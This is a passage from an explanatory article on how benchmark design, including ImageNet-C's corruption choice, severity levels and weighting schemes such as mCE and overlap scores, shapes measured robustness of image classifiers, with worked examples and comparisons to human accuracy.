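# How the choice of test images changes the measured robustness of image classifiers

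## What a robustness score averages over

An image classifier is a program that gives a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "toucan" or "pelican". Most research on classifiers uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 categories. Developers train a classifier on one part of the collection, the training images, and count its mistakes on a separate part, the validation images. Its clean accuracy is the share of validation images for which its best guess is correct, and its clean error is the share for which that guess is wrong.

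Cameras in use produce other kinds of image, because lenses frost over, hands shake, and phones compress files before sending them. A distribution shift is a difference between the images a classifier learned from and those it receives in a test or in use. The correct label usually stays the same. A photo of a pelican in fog, for example, should still be labelled "pelican". *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) calls this case covariate shift, the statistical term for a change in the distribution of images that leaves the probability of each label given the image unchanged.

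A robust classifier keeps most of its performance when images are altered. Researchers usually report robustness as a single average over a set of altered images, so the score depends on which images are in the set.

### How ImageNet-C works

The most widely used set is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. By "corruption" they mean an alteration, such as noise, blur or simulated fog, that a program applies to a clean photograph. Most robustness research at the time measured worst-case performance, using adversarial examples, which are images that someone has changed very slightly to fool a particular classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure average performance on faults that occur without an attacker. They also wanted a fixed public test, to prevent "moving goal posts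 and result cherry picking".

"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" applies 15 corruptions, in four groups, to the ImageNet validation images. The table gives the average error of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, on each corruption. Its error on the uncorrupted images is 43.5%.

| Group | Corruptions, with AlexNet's average error |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 88.6%, shot 89.4%, impulse 92.3% |
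| Blur | defocus 82.0%, frosted glass 82.6%, motion 78.6%, zoom 79.8% |
| Weather | snow 86.7%, frost 82.7%, fog 81.9%, brightness 56.5% |
| Digital | contrast 85.3%, elastic stretching 64.6%, pixelation 71.8%, JPEG compression 60.7% |

Most of the 15 corruptions have a physical counterpart. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and bit errors can cause impulse noise. Each corruption is applied at five severities, from barely visible to nearly destructive, which gives 75 altered versions of the validation set. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same severity. For example, each image gets a different fog pattern.

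Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because a classifier fitted to them would look more robust than it is. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation. They also made small-image versions of the benchmark, such as CIFAR-10-C. In the first version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), they reported that results on 32-by-32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones, which is a reason not to assume that a CIFAR score applies to ImageNet.

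ImageNet-C is still in use. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) applies it alongside several newer corruption sets.

### From 75 error rates to one number

Testing a classifier on ImageNet-C yields 75 error rates. Write E<sub>s,c</sub> for the classifier's error on corruption c at severity s, and A<sub>s,c</sub> for AlexNet's error on the same images. The corruption error (CE) divides one by the other after adding up the five severities:

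$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} A_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 results, and lower is better:

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \text{CE}_c$$

The division accounts for some corruptions being harder than others. Fog hides an object more than brightening does, so 50% error in fog is a better result than 50% error on brightened images. Both CE and mCE are normally multiplied by 100, so AlexNet scores 100.

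An mCE is therefore not the percentage of images a model gets wrong. ResNet-50, a standard network from the mid-2010s, has an mCE of 76.7, but its average error rate is about 61%. The second figure comes from multiplying each of its 15 published corruption errors by AlexNet's error rate on that corruption and averaging the results.

A classifier can get a low mCE simply by being accurate to begin with. To measure the decline itself, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error first:

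$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}})}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (A_{s,c} - A_{\text{clean}})}$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich's paper prints this formula without the inner brackets, so a reader could think the clean error is subtracted once instead of at each of the five severities. *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms* (2020) includes the brackets, and the published numbers agree with that reading. For ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise, subtracting at every severity gives 104, as in Hendrycks and Dietterich's table, while subtracting once gives about 83.

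Two simpler measures don't use AlexNet as a baseline. Accuracy lost is clean accuracy minus average accuracy on the corrupted images, and the accuracy ratio is that average divided by clean accuracy. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) calls this ratio the retention rate and reports it alongside mCE.

These measures can rank the robustness of two classifiers differently. In an invented example where every corruption produces the same error, model A has 20% clean error and 50% corrupted error, model B has 30% and 55%, and AlexNet has 43% and 80%.

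| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| mCE (lower is better) | 50/80 = 62.5 | 55/80 = 68.75 | A |
| Relative mCE (lower is better) | 30/37 ≈ 81 | 25/37 ≈ 68 | B |
| Accuracy lost (lower is better) | 30 points | 25 points | B |
| Accuracy ratio (higher is better) | 50/80 = 62.5% | 45/70 ≈ 64.3% | B |

(That 62.5 turns up twice for model A is a coincidence of the chosen numbers.)

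Model A is the better choice for labeling corrupted photographs, because it gets 50 in 100 right and B gets 45. B's accuracy falls less partly because it was lower to begin with. A program that guesses at random among 1,000 labels loses no accuracy under corruption, so its relative mCE is zero. The relative measures are more useful for judging whether a new design or training method has improved robustness beyond raising accuracy in general.

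Real networks show the same reversals. ResNet-50 has a much better mCE than AlexNet, 76.7 against 100, but a slightly worse relative mCE, 105.0 against 100. From this Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two designs. The simpler measures also disagree about these two networks. The rounded published figures imply that AlexNet loses about 35 points of accuracy and ResNet-50 about 37, which makes AlexNet marginally better, but ResNet-50 has a much better accuracy ratio, 51% against 37%.

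The ratio of corrupted to clean score is higher for more accurate models whenever corruption lowers every model's score by the same number of points. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, found this pattern in object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. When they gave one detector a stronger underlying network, its score on clean images rose from 36.3 to 41.3 and its score on corrupted images from 18.2 to 23.4. The loss stayed at about 18 points, but the ratio rose from 50% to 57%. Michaelis and colleagues rank models by corrupted score and require the clean score and the ratio to be reported with it, which seems sensible because none of the three can replace the other two.

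The names of these measures are not stable across papers, so a reader has to check the formula before comparing scores:

- *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) uses "mCE" for a plain error rate with no AlexNet in it.
- *Suppress and Diversify* uses the same abbreviation for an average across four benchmarks.
- *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) averages over 19 corruptions of small images and divides by the errors of a ResNet18.
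- *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about images, averages over 49.
- In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), on microscope images of tissue, "relative corruption error" means corrupted error divided by clean error.

Even papers that use ImageNet-C average over different sets of corruptions. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), for example, includes the four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for tuning.

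### The weights inside the average

A plain average over ImageNet-C gives each of the 75 error rates a weight of 1/75 and every shift outside the benchmark a weight of zero. mCE divides each weight by AlexNet's average error on the same corruption, so corruptions on which AlexNet made fewer errors count for more. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% on brightness and 92.3% on impulse noise, so one percentage point of error on brightness changes mCE 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise.

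Relative mCE exaggerates this because it divides by AlexNet's decline, which is small for mild corruptions. AlexNet declines by 13 points on brightness and 49 on impulse noise, so brightness gets nearly four times the weight. A single corruption can also shift the average. SqueezeNet, a compact network, has a relative mCE of 117.9, but its relative error on JPEG compression is 229, and the mean of the other 14 corruptions is about 110.

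Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do" for the division, even one that is always wrong, which would turn the mCE into a plain average. The choice of baseline can change the order of models on the mean, although, as *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* notes, a shared reference model cannot change their order on any individual corruption. Suppose, again with invented figures, that model C has 40% error on brightness and 70% on impulse noise, while model D has 45% and 64%. D has the lower plain average, 54.5 against 55, but after division by AlexNet's errors C has the lower score, 73.3 against 74.5.

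No set of weights for the corruptions is neutral. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions, weighted by their approximate frequency in the real world, but the benchmark weights its 15 corruptions equally. Noise makes up a fifth of the score because three of the corruptions are kinds of noise, while fog makes up a fifteenth. Fog's share is probably too low for a harbour camera and is too high for a warehouse scanner. The corruptions also overlap, so several may partly measure the same ability. Because 15 is a small sample of the possible corruptions, the mean needs a confidence interval.

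In the published results, ResNet-18 has a lower mCE than the older VGG-19 (84.7 against 88.9), but VGG-19 has lower corruption errors on fog (75 against 78) and brightness (68 against 69). A test set of those two corruptions alone would reverse the ranking. Much of ResNet-18's overall lead comes from pixelation, where its corruption error is 80 and VGG-19's is 102.

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) studied the same effect across machine learning. They write that benchmarks "encode values about what is salient and important". They recomputed the average scores of more than 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, for every possible selection of tasks. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first. They also point out that averaging favours all-round models over those that do one thing very well, which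 may not be what a particular user needs. Their results are for language tasks, but averaging works the same way for scores on corrupted images.

### Coverage of types, strengths and combinations

Test-set coverage is how much of the range of relevant shifts a test set includes. A set can cover many types of shift and still miss most of the strengths at which they occur, or most of their combinations.

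ImageNet-C has 15 types of corruption, and as Michaelis and colleagues note, nobody can test all possible corruptions. Each type's contribution to the score also depends on the training images. Networks trained only on ImageNet had little exposure to artificial noise or blur. Many newer ones train on huge collections of web images, where Li and colleagues easily found examples resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions. A good score from such a network may reflect familiarity with the corruptions, so some types no longer test a shift from its training images. Li and colleagues' own benchmark uses six deliberately artificial distortions, including mosaics of small pictures and bent vertical lines.

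The five severity levels also have equal weight, as if severe fog were as common as light haze. Averaging them hides how quickly errors rise with severity. A hypothetical classifier with errors of 20, 25, 30, 50 and 75% across the five levels has the same mean, 40%, as one with errors of 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42%, though the two would behave very differently in mild weather. The same severity number can also mean a much larger distortion for one corruption type than for another. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far each step changes the image and found uneven spacing within ImageNet-C's own corruptions.

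Researchers disagree about where the severity scale should end. *SwordBench* (2026) drops severity 5 because the object is often no longer visible. Li and colleagues set their top level so that either people or a standard network would do no better than chance, to leave room for future models to improve.

A photograph from a moving car on a foggy evening has fog, low light, motion blur and sensor noise at once. ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, apart from the light JPEG compression used to save every file. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention in their introduction that people cope with novel combinations of corruptions, but ImageNet-C does not test classifiers on them. Becker and colleagues' object-detection benchmark also applies only one degradation at a time.

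The reason is partly the number of tests required. Fifteen corruptions make 105 pairs, and with five severities for each corruption in a pair, there are 2,625 conditions to test instead of 75. The number doubles if order counts, as it should, since blurring smooths away noise that is already in an image but not noise that is added later. *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (2021) tested pairs and found that training on corrupted images often helped AlexNet on them but lowered ResNet50's mean accuracy. A score from single corruptions can represent performance on pairs only if errors under two corruptions can be predicted from the errors under each, and the 75 error rates of ImageNet-C don't show whether they can.

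## Choosing the types and strengths of corruption

Anyone who builds a corruption test has to pick a short list from an unlimited number of possible corruptions and decide how strong to make each one. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, describe how they did this for MNIST, an older collection of small black-and-white images of handwritten digits. They gathered 31 corruptions from earlier work, including noise, blur, rotation and superimposed zigzags, and kept 15 of them. They had four requirements:

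- The corruption lowers the accuracy of various models.
- A person still reads the same digit.
- The corruption could plausibly occur in use.
- The set as a whole is broad and avoids repetition.

To check for repetition, they trained small networks on many combinations of the 31 corruptions and avoided groups on which the networks performed alike. They gave each corruption a single strength, high enough to cause errors, and confirmed by eye that the digits stayed readable. The third requirement was loose enough that the final set includes images an edge-detection program has reduced to outlines.

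The choice of the 15 corruptions had a large effect on the results. A plain network got 99.2% of the clean digits right and 90.7% of the corrupted ones. (The published mean of 91.2% also counts the clean images.) Two corruptions, moving the digit off-centre and reducing it to outlines, accounted for 55% of its errors on corrupted digits.

Mu and Gilmer also tested five networks with special designs or training, and all five had lower averages than the plain one. The lowest, a capsule network, averaged 76.1% over the 15 corruptions. Without its three worst results, on brightness, stripes and fog, it averages 89.7%, 0.3 points behind the plain network. Leaving those out favors the capsule network, but a benchmark builder who happened to choose only the other 12 corruptions would have ranked it second of the six networks instead of last.

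One test for repetition is to train a network on every corruption except one and test it on the one left out. If accuracy on it rises a lot, the other corruptions already covered most of what it measures. Mu and Gilmer did this with their 31 candidates, and average accuracy on the missing corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar test on 13 corruptions from CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of ImageNet-C. Its published figures give an average rise from 76.4% to 91.9%. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 68% to 93%, while accuracy on brightened images fell slightly.

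Training on the other corruptions removed about two-thirds of the errors on CIFAR-10-C but only about a seventh on the digits. The comparison is rough, because the images and networks differ and the digits left less room for improvement, but the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, which are mostly those of ImageNet-C, overlap much more than the digit corruptions do.

### The overlap score

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, proposed a way to measure repetition between any two corruptions. They say that two corruptions overlap when networks that are robust to one tend to be robust to the other. Their score takes two corruptions, c1 and c2, and three copies of the same network:

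1. Train the first copy, "standard", on clean images only. Train the second, m1, with corruption c1 on half the images in each batch, and the third, m2, with c2 on half the images.
2. Test all three on clean images, on images with c1 and on images with c2.
3. For each network and corruption, calculate the accuracy ratio R (corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy).
4. Combine the ratios as follows:

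$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m1}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_2}^{m2}-R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m2}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_1}^{m1}-R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}\right)\right\}$$

The first fraction compares two gains in robustness to c2. The top is the gain from training on c1, and the bottom is the gain from training on c2 itself. The second fraction does the same for c1. Here is an invented example with noise as c1 and blur as c2:

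| Network | Accuracy ratio on noise | Accuracy ratio on blur |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| m1, trained on noise | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| m2, trained on blur | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Training on noise gives a quarter of the gain on blur that training on blur gives (0.10/0.40 = 0.25). Training on blur gives 30% of the gain on noise that training on noise gives (0.15/0.50 = 0.30). The overlap score is the average of these two ratios, 0.275.

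If c1 and c2 are the same corruption, both fractions equal 1 and so does the score. If training on either one does nothing for the other, the score is 0. It is also 0 when training on one makes the network worse at the other, because the formula replaces negative values with zero. A score of 0 can therefore mean that two corruptions are unrelated or that there is a trade-off between them, a difference that matters to a builder.

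The method requires only one trained network per corruption to score all 105 pairs of corruptions in ImageNet-C. Laugros and colleagues did this for two network designs, training 30 networks in total. The work took two weeks on one graphics card.

The score is based on the assumption that if training on one corruption improves robustness to another, robustness to the two will also be correlated in networks trained in other ways. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tested this assumption in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* on 40 corruptions, which they sorted into six categories by their overlap scores. Across 21 existing models, the average correlation in robustness was 0.67 for corruptions in the same category and 0.10 for corruptions in different ones. This is good evidence for the score, although it comes from the team that proposed it and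 from models of 2021 or earlier.

The score may work less well for newer networks trained on web images. If a network already classifies blurred images well, training it on blur improves it little, so the score's denominator is close to zero and small measurement errors can change the result greatly.

### How ImageNet-C counts texture damage several times

Laugros and colleagues calculated the overlap scores for ImageNet-C using 100 of its 1,000 categories. The three noises overlapped strongly with one another. The corruptions that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlapped with each other, and the pattern was very similar for both network designs. Nine of the 15 corruptions damage texture, so a network that copes well with such damage improves its score on all nine.

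To see whether this affects published scores, they split ImageNet-C in two. The first group has the eight corruptions that overlap most with the rest: three noises, four blurs and pixelation. The second has the other seven, including JPEG compression. They then compared a standard ResNet-50 with four versions that other researchers had trained for robustness:

- SIN+IN learns from ordinary photographs and from copies with the texture of paintings.
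- AugMix learns from blends of several altered copies of each image.
- ANT learns from noise that a second network has learned to make as harmful as possible.
- DeepAugment learns from copies that a distorted image-processing network has produced.

The table shows their corruption errors, where lower is better. The "all 15" column is a weighted average of the two rounded group scores.

| Model | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | All 15 | Border | Obstruction |
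|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 77.3 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 69.6 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 65.5 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 63.7 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60.9 | 60 | 72 |

All four robust versions improved more on the first group than on the second. ANT, for example, improved by 21 points on the first and 5 on the second. Laugros and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance of ImageNet-C, which researchers used as their reference when developing AugMix, ANT and DeepAugment.

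The ranking of ANT and AugMix depends on the weights. ANT is better on the first group (60 against 66) and AugMix is better on the second (65 against 68). If w is the weight of the first group, the two scores are:

$$\text{ANT} = 60w + 68(1-w) \qquad \text{AugMix} = 66w + 65(1-w)$$

ANT and AugMix score equally when w, the weight of the first group, is one-third. ImageNet-C gives that group a weight of 8/15, or 53%, so ANT leads with the lower score, 63.7 to 65.5. If the group's eight overlapping corruptions counted as one, their combined weight would be one-eighth and AugMix would lead, 65.1 to 67.0. Because the published group scores are whole numbers, the weight at which the methods tie could be anywhere from about 0.22 to 0.44.

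Giving equal weight to Hendrycks and Dietterich's four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital) would slightly increase the imbalance. Noise and blur would make up half of the average and pixelation another sixteenth, so the overlapping corruptions would have 56% of the weight.

The weights don't affect every comparison. DeepAugment has the lowest error in both groups, so it comes first however they are weighted.

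Laugros and colleagues object to the imbalance because they don't think robustness to several kinds of blur matters more than robustness to changes in lighting. That seems right for a general benchmark, though a user whose images are mostly blurred might want blur to count for more.

### Corruptions that ImageNet-C does not cover

A benchmark can also leave out a kind of corruption altogether. Laugros and colleagues created several further corruptions, such as simulated rain and image shear, and calculated their overlap with all 15 in ImageNet-C. Two of them had a score of zero with every one:

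- **Border** paints a frame 10 to 45 pixels wide in one random shade around the edge of the image. On an image 224 pixels wide, this hides between 17% and 64% of the picture.
- **Obstruction** covers a randomly placed square with one random shade. The square is 50 to 120 pixels wide and hides between 5% and 29% of the picture.

Three of the four robust models had higher errors than the standard ResNet-50 on both the border and obstruction corruptions. The fourth, AugMix, did slightly better than the ResNet-50 on border and equally well on obstruction. DeepAugment had the best ImageNet-C score of the five models but the worst scores on border and obstruction. Someone who used only ImageNet-C to choose a classifier for a camera whose view is often partly blocked would make the wrong choice.

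The problem is visible only in the separate scores. Adding the two corruptions to the average would not change the order of the models, because two of 17 equally weighted tests have too little influence. DeepAugment would still come first with 61.5, followed by ANT with 63.8 and AugMix with 64.5, and the standard ResNet-50 would still be last with 75.0.

Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it doesn't overlap with any already there. Following this rule strictly would leave only one kind of noise in the benchmark. In follow-up work, they relaxed the rule and also built sets with the same number of overlapping corruptions (two or three) from each category.

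These results are for ResNet-50 models from around 2020, but larger networks can still misclassify partly covered objects. Li and colleagues tested one trained on about two billion web images. In a 16-category task, it correctly identified 99.8% of clean photographs, but only 24.6% when stickers covered parts of the image. Newer test sets also include more corruptions of this kind, such as the borders and three types of mask in *VLM-RobustBench*.

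### Why noise and blur go together

Yin and colleagues had already suggested why some corruptions overlap. The Fourier transform expresses any image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the image and carry its overall brightness and large shapes, while high-frequency patterns change every few pixels and carry edges and texture.

Yin and colleagues applied it to the difference between each corrupted image and its original. Most of the energy in photographs is at low frequencies. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so compared with a photograph it is a high-frequency corruption. Many kinds of blur also mainly affect high frequencies, because they remove fine detail. Fog and loss of contrast mainly change the low ones. For an image X and a corrupted version C(X), the high-frequency share of the change is

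$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

where H is a filter that removes the low frequencies.

Yin and colleagues hypothesized that training on noise teaches a network to ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones, which should improve accuracy on noise and blur but reduce it in fog. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet in several ways and tested it on 12 of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. AutoAugment, in the last column, is a varied mixture of image alterations that its designers had tuned for clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the benchmark tests those. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

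| Test images | Normal training | Training on Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 58.0 |
| Glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 50.7 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 65.3 |
| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 56.6 |
| Average of 12 corruptions | 50.9 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| Average without the three noises | 53.5 | 53.7 | 58.9 |

The last row is calculated from the published results. Over all 12 corruptions, training on noise seems to raise robustness by 6.5 points. Without the three noise corruptions, the gain is about a quarter of a point, because worse results on fog, contrast and brightness nearly cancel the better results on blur and compression. On fog and contrast alone, training on noise lowers robustness by about 9 points.

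Yin and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by filtering the images before passing them to the network. When they removed high frequencies on ImageNet, accuracy on glass blur rose from 42% to 60% and accuracy on fog fell from 57% to 40%. When they removed low frequencies, accuracy on fog rose to 65% and accuracy on Gaussian noise fell from 45% to 40%.

They also added noise of a fixed total strength, limited to chosen frequencies. When the noise disturbed only the lowest frequencies of CIFAR-10 images, the normally trained network made less than half as many errors as the networks trained on noise or on adversarial examples. At high frequencies, those two networks did far better than the normally trained one.

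Because of these trade-offs, two summary scores can rank the same networks differently. On CIFAR-10-C, the network trained on adversarial examples had a higher average accuracy than the normal network (81% against 77%) but a worse mCE (108 against 100). Yin and colleagues used the normal network as the baseline for mCE, and because that network makes few errors on fog and brightness, those corruptions get extra weight in the score.

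Yin and colleagues found that frequency alone does not explain robustness to fog. They trained a network on "fog noise" that had the same average strength as simulated fog at every frequency. If only frequency mattered, the network should have improved in fog, but its accuracy fell from 96% to 91% in the lightest fog and from 74% to 46% in the densest. They suspect that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because most of a photograph's content is at low frequencies.

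Later work also suggests that frequency is only a partial explanation. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its training images, training method and design, so two corruptions that overlap for one network may not overlap for another. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) points to a training method that made networks rely more on shape without making them more robust to common corruptions, which counts against the related idea that networks fail because they rely on texture more than shape.

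### Choosing the strengths

Most benchmarks apply each corruption at a few fixed strengths, so they can miss the strength at which a network starts to fail. Suppose network A recognises objects reliably until fog reaches a strength of 3.1 on the five-step scale, and network B until 3.9, and each fails completely beyond its limit. A test at steps 1 to 5 gives them the same score, although B can handle fog almost a full step stronger.

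Average scores also understate the differences between networks when they include strengths at which every network gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. If two networks differ by 20 points at one of five strengths and are equal at the other four, their averages differ by only 4 points. Li and colleagues found that the scores of modern networks levelled off on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C but still varied widely on LAION-C. Across nine networks trained on web images, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27% on LAION-C and about 10% on other common test sets.

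When a corruption is very strong, a low score may mean only that the object is no longer visible. Li and colleagues checked for this by training a large network on the LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 25% to 67% on stickers. These gains show that the distorted pictures still contained enough information for the network to classify many more of them correctly, but they do not measure its robustness to unfamiliar images.

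A severity number is also a poor guide to difficulty. In *SwordBench*, the accuracy of CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, starts to fall visibly at severity 3 with Gaussian noise but only at severity 4 with shot noise. A test that stopped at severity 2 would therefore show little effect from either type of noise.

The mismatch is larger between corruptions of different kinds. *VLM-RobustBench* reports results for nine models that answer questions about images. On one set of questions, the mildest glass blur lowered their accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while the strongest darkening lowered it by only 1.6. Depending on the model, between 64% and 90% of mild corruptions lowered accuracy by one point or less, but a few lowered it much more, by up to 10.8 points for one model. The exact figures may not carry over to image classifiers, which do a different task.

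### Measuring strength by visual change

The same setting can also affect two photographs differently. Brightening can reveal an object in a dark picture and wash it out in a bright one. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, therefore measured strength by how much the image changes for a viewer. They used Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an existing measure that estimates how much of the information a person could get from the original is still available in the altered image. They define visual change as

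$$\Delta_v = \max(0,\ 1 - \text{VIF})$$

An unchanged image has a value of 0, and an image that has lost all its visual information has a value of 1. In one example, an image with a barely visible layer of frost has a value of 0.005, and two images with much heavier frost have values of 0.71 and 0.96.

They divided the scale from 0 to 1 into 40 equal parts and counted a part as covered if a test set had at least 20 images in it. For their own test sets, they picked settings at random from the whole range of each corruption. The table shows how much of the scale each test set covers.

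| Corruption | ImageNet-C | Shen and colleagues' sets |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
| Defocus blur | 53.8% | 92.3% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |
| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Impulse noise | 38.5% | 64.1% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Glass blur | 33.3% | 94.9% |

The new sets cover more of the scale with 50,000 images per corruption instead of 250,000. Their coverage of shot and impulse noise is still fairly low. The amount of noise grows exponentially with the setting, so random settings rarely produce very small changes.

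Shen and colleagues score a network by drawing a smooth curve of its accuracy against visual change and measuring the area under the curve. This gives every degree of visual change the same weight, regardless of how many test images fall there. They say that other weights are possible, such as more weight on heavy snow for a system in the Arctic. VIF works only for changes to pixel values, so their method can't yet measure rotation or other changes of shape.

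This way of scoring changed some comparisons between networks. Almost none of the ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise have a visual change below 0.5, so the ImageNet-C score hardly reflects how networks handle mild noise. Two versions of NoisyMix had almost the same accuracy on those images, but the newer version did better over the full range of visual change. SIN, which was trained only on images with painted textures, was more accurate than a related network, SIN_IN_IN, on the ImageNet-C noise images but less accurate over the full range.

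### Comparing networks with people

To find out how far networks were from human performance, Shen and colleagues also recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They used answers from the 7,718 participants who passed their checks. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Random noise appeared between images to limit how long people could process each one. The study used 14 corruptions and collected about 70,000 answers on corrupted images and 50,000 on originals. No participant saw the same photograph twice, with or without a corruption.

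They compared these results with about 20 networks, after grouping each network's 1,000 labels into the same 16 categories. Their main measure compares the accuracy curves of people and networks:

$$\text{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{\text{area by which the human curve is above the network's}}{\text{area under the human curve}}$$

A score of 1 on the Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) means the network is at least as accurate as the average person at every degree of visual change. A standard ResNet-50 scored 0.64 on median blur, 0.57 on glass blur and 0.52 on frost.

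No network reached 1 for accuracy with Gaussian noise. The best three were more accurate than people when visual change was above 0.85, where human accuracy had already dropped sharply. These three also fully matched people on a second measure, how often the answer stays the same after the corruption, whether right or wrong. Shen and colleagues concluded that the gap between people and networks was wider than earlier research had found, especially for blur.

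A year later, Li and colleagues got results more favourable to networks. They collected 11,400 answers from 19 people in a laboratory. In most cases, the best network matched or beat the best person. Networks were far ahead when stickers or shapes covered the object or when a checkerboard pattern changed its brightness. People and networks were about equal on mosaics, glitch effects and bent vertical lines, but people beat every network on the strongest version of the vertical lines.

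The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they tested different distortions under different conditions. Li and colleagues compared the best of 58 networks with the best person, and showed each image for 2.5 seconds. Shen and colleagues compared networks with the average person, who had 0.2 seconds to look. A claim that networks have or haven't caught up with people therefore only makes sense for a particular set of distortions and a particular viewing time.

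In tests with people, the accuracy curves for four kinds of noise (shot, impulse, Gaussian and uniform) were statistically indistinguishable. The same was true of five kinds of blur, though not of motion blur. Shen and colleagues suggest that researchers can save money by testing people on one corruption from each group and reusing the results for the others.

Testing networks with only one of Gaussian and uniform noise would be risky, because it would miss a difference at high strengths. The networks performed about equally well with both types up to a visual change of about 0.8, but did better with uniform noise above that.

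## Holding out corruptions unlike the training augmentations

Developers often make a classifier more robust through data augmentation, training it on altered copies of the training images. Researchers usually leave the test corruptions out of this training, as Hendrycks and Dietterich asked. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), for example, notes that the augmentations in AugMix and DeepAugment share no corruption with ImageNet-C.

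Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) do not follow this rule in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*. They add Gaussian or impulse noise to the training images at regular intervals and then test on ImageNet-C, which contains both. Some of the improvement in the ImageNet-C average may therefore come from noise the network was trained on. Their results on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other depictions of objects, do not have this problem.

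Leaving out exact matches may not be enough either. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained several networks on the small CIFAR-10 images, using one kind of alteration for each network, and tested them on motion blur. Three of the alterations were geometric (shifting, slanting and rotating) and three changed the colours. As in AugMix, each training image could be an overlay of several altered copies.

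None of the six training schemes included motion blur. The networks trained on geometric alterations still made far fewer errors on motion-blurred images than a network trained on clean images, while those trained on colour changes did no better than the clean-image network. Geometric alterations probably helped because several slightly shifted copies of a picture, laid over one another, look like a blurred picture.

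### Measuring how closely training resembles the test

To study this systematically, Mintun and colleagues needed a number for how alike two alterations are. They took a network trained with only the standard augmentation and used its last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it works out the label, as a description of each image. The description of an alteration t is the average change it makes to that list:

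$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_S}\left[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\right]$$

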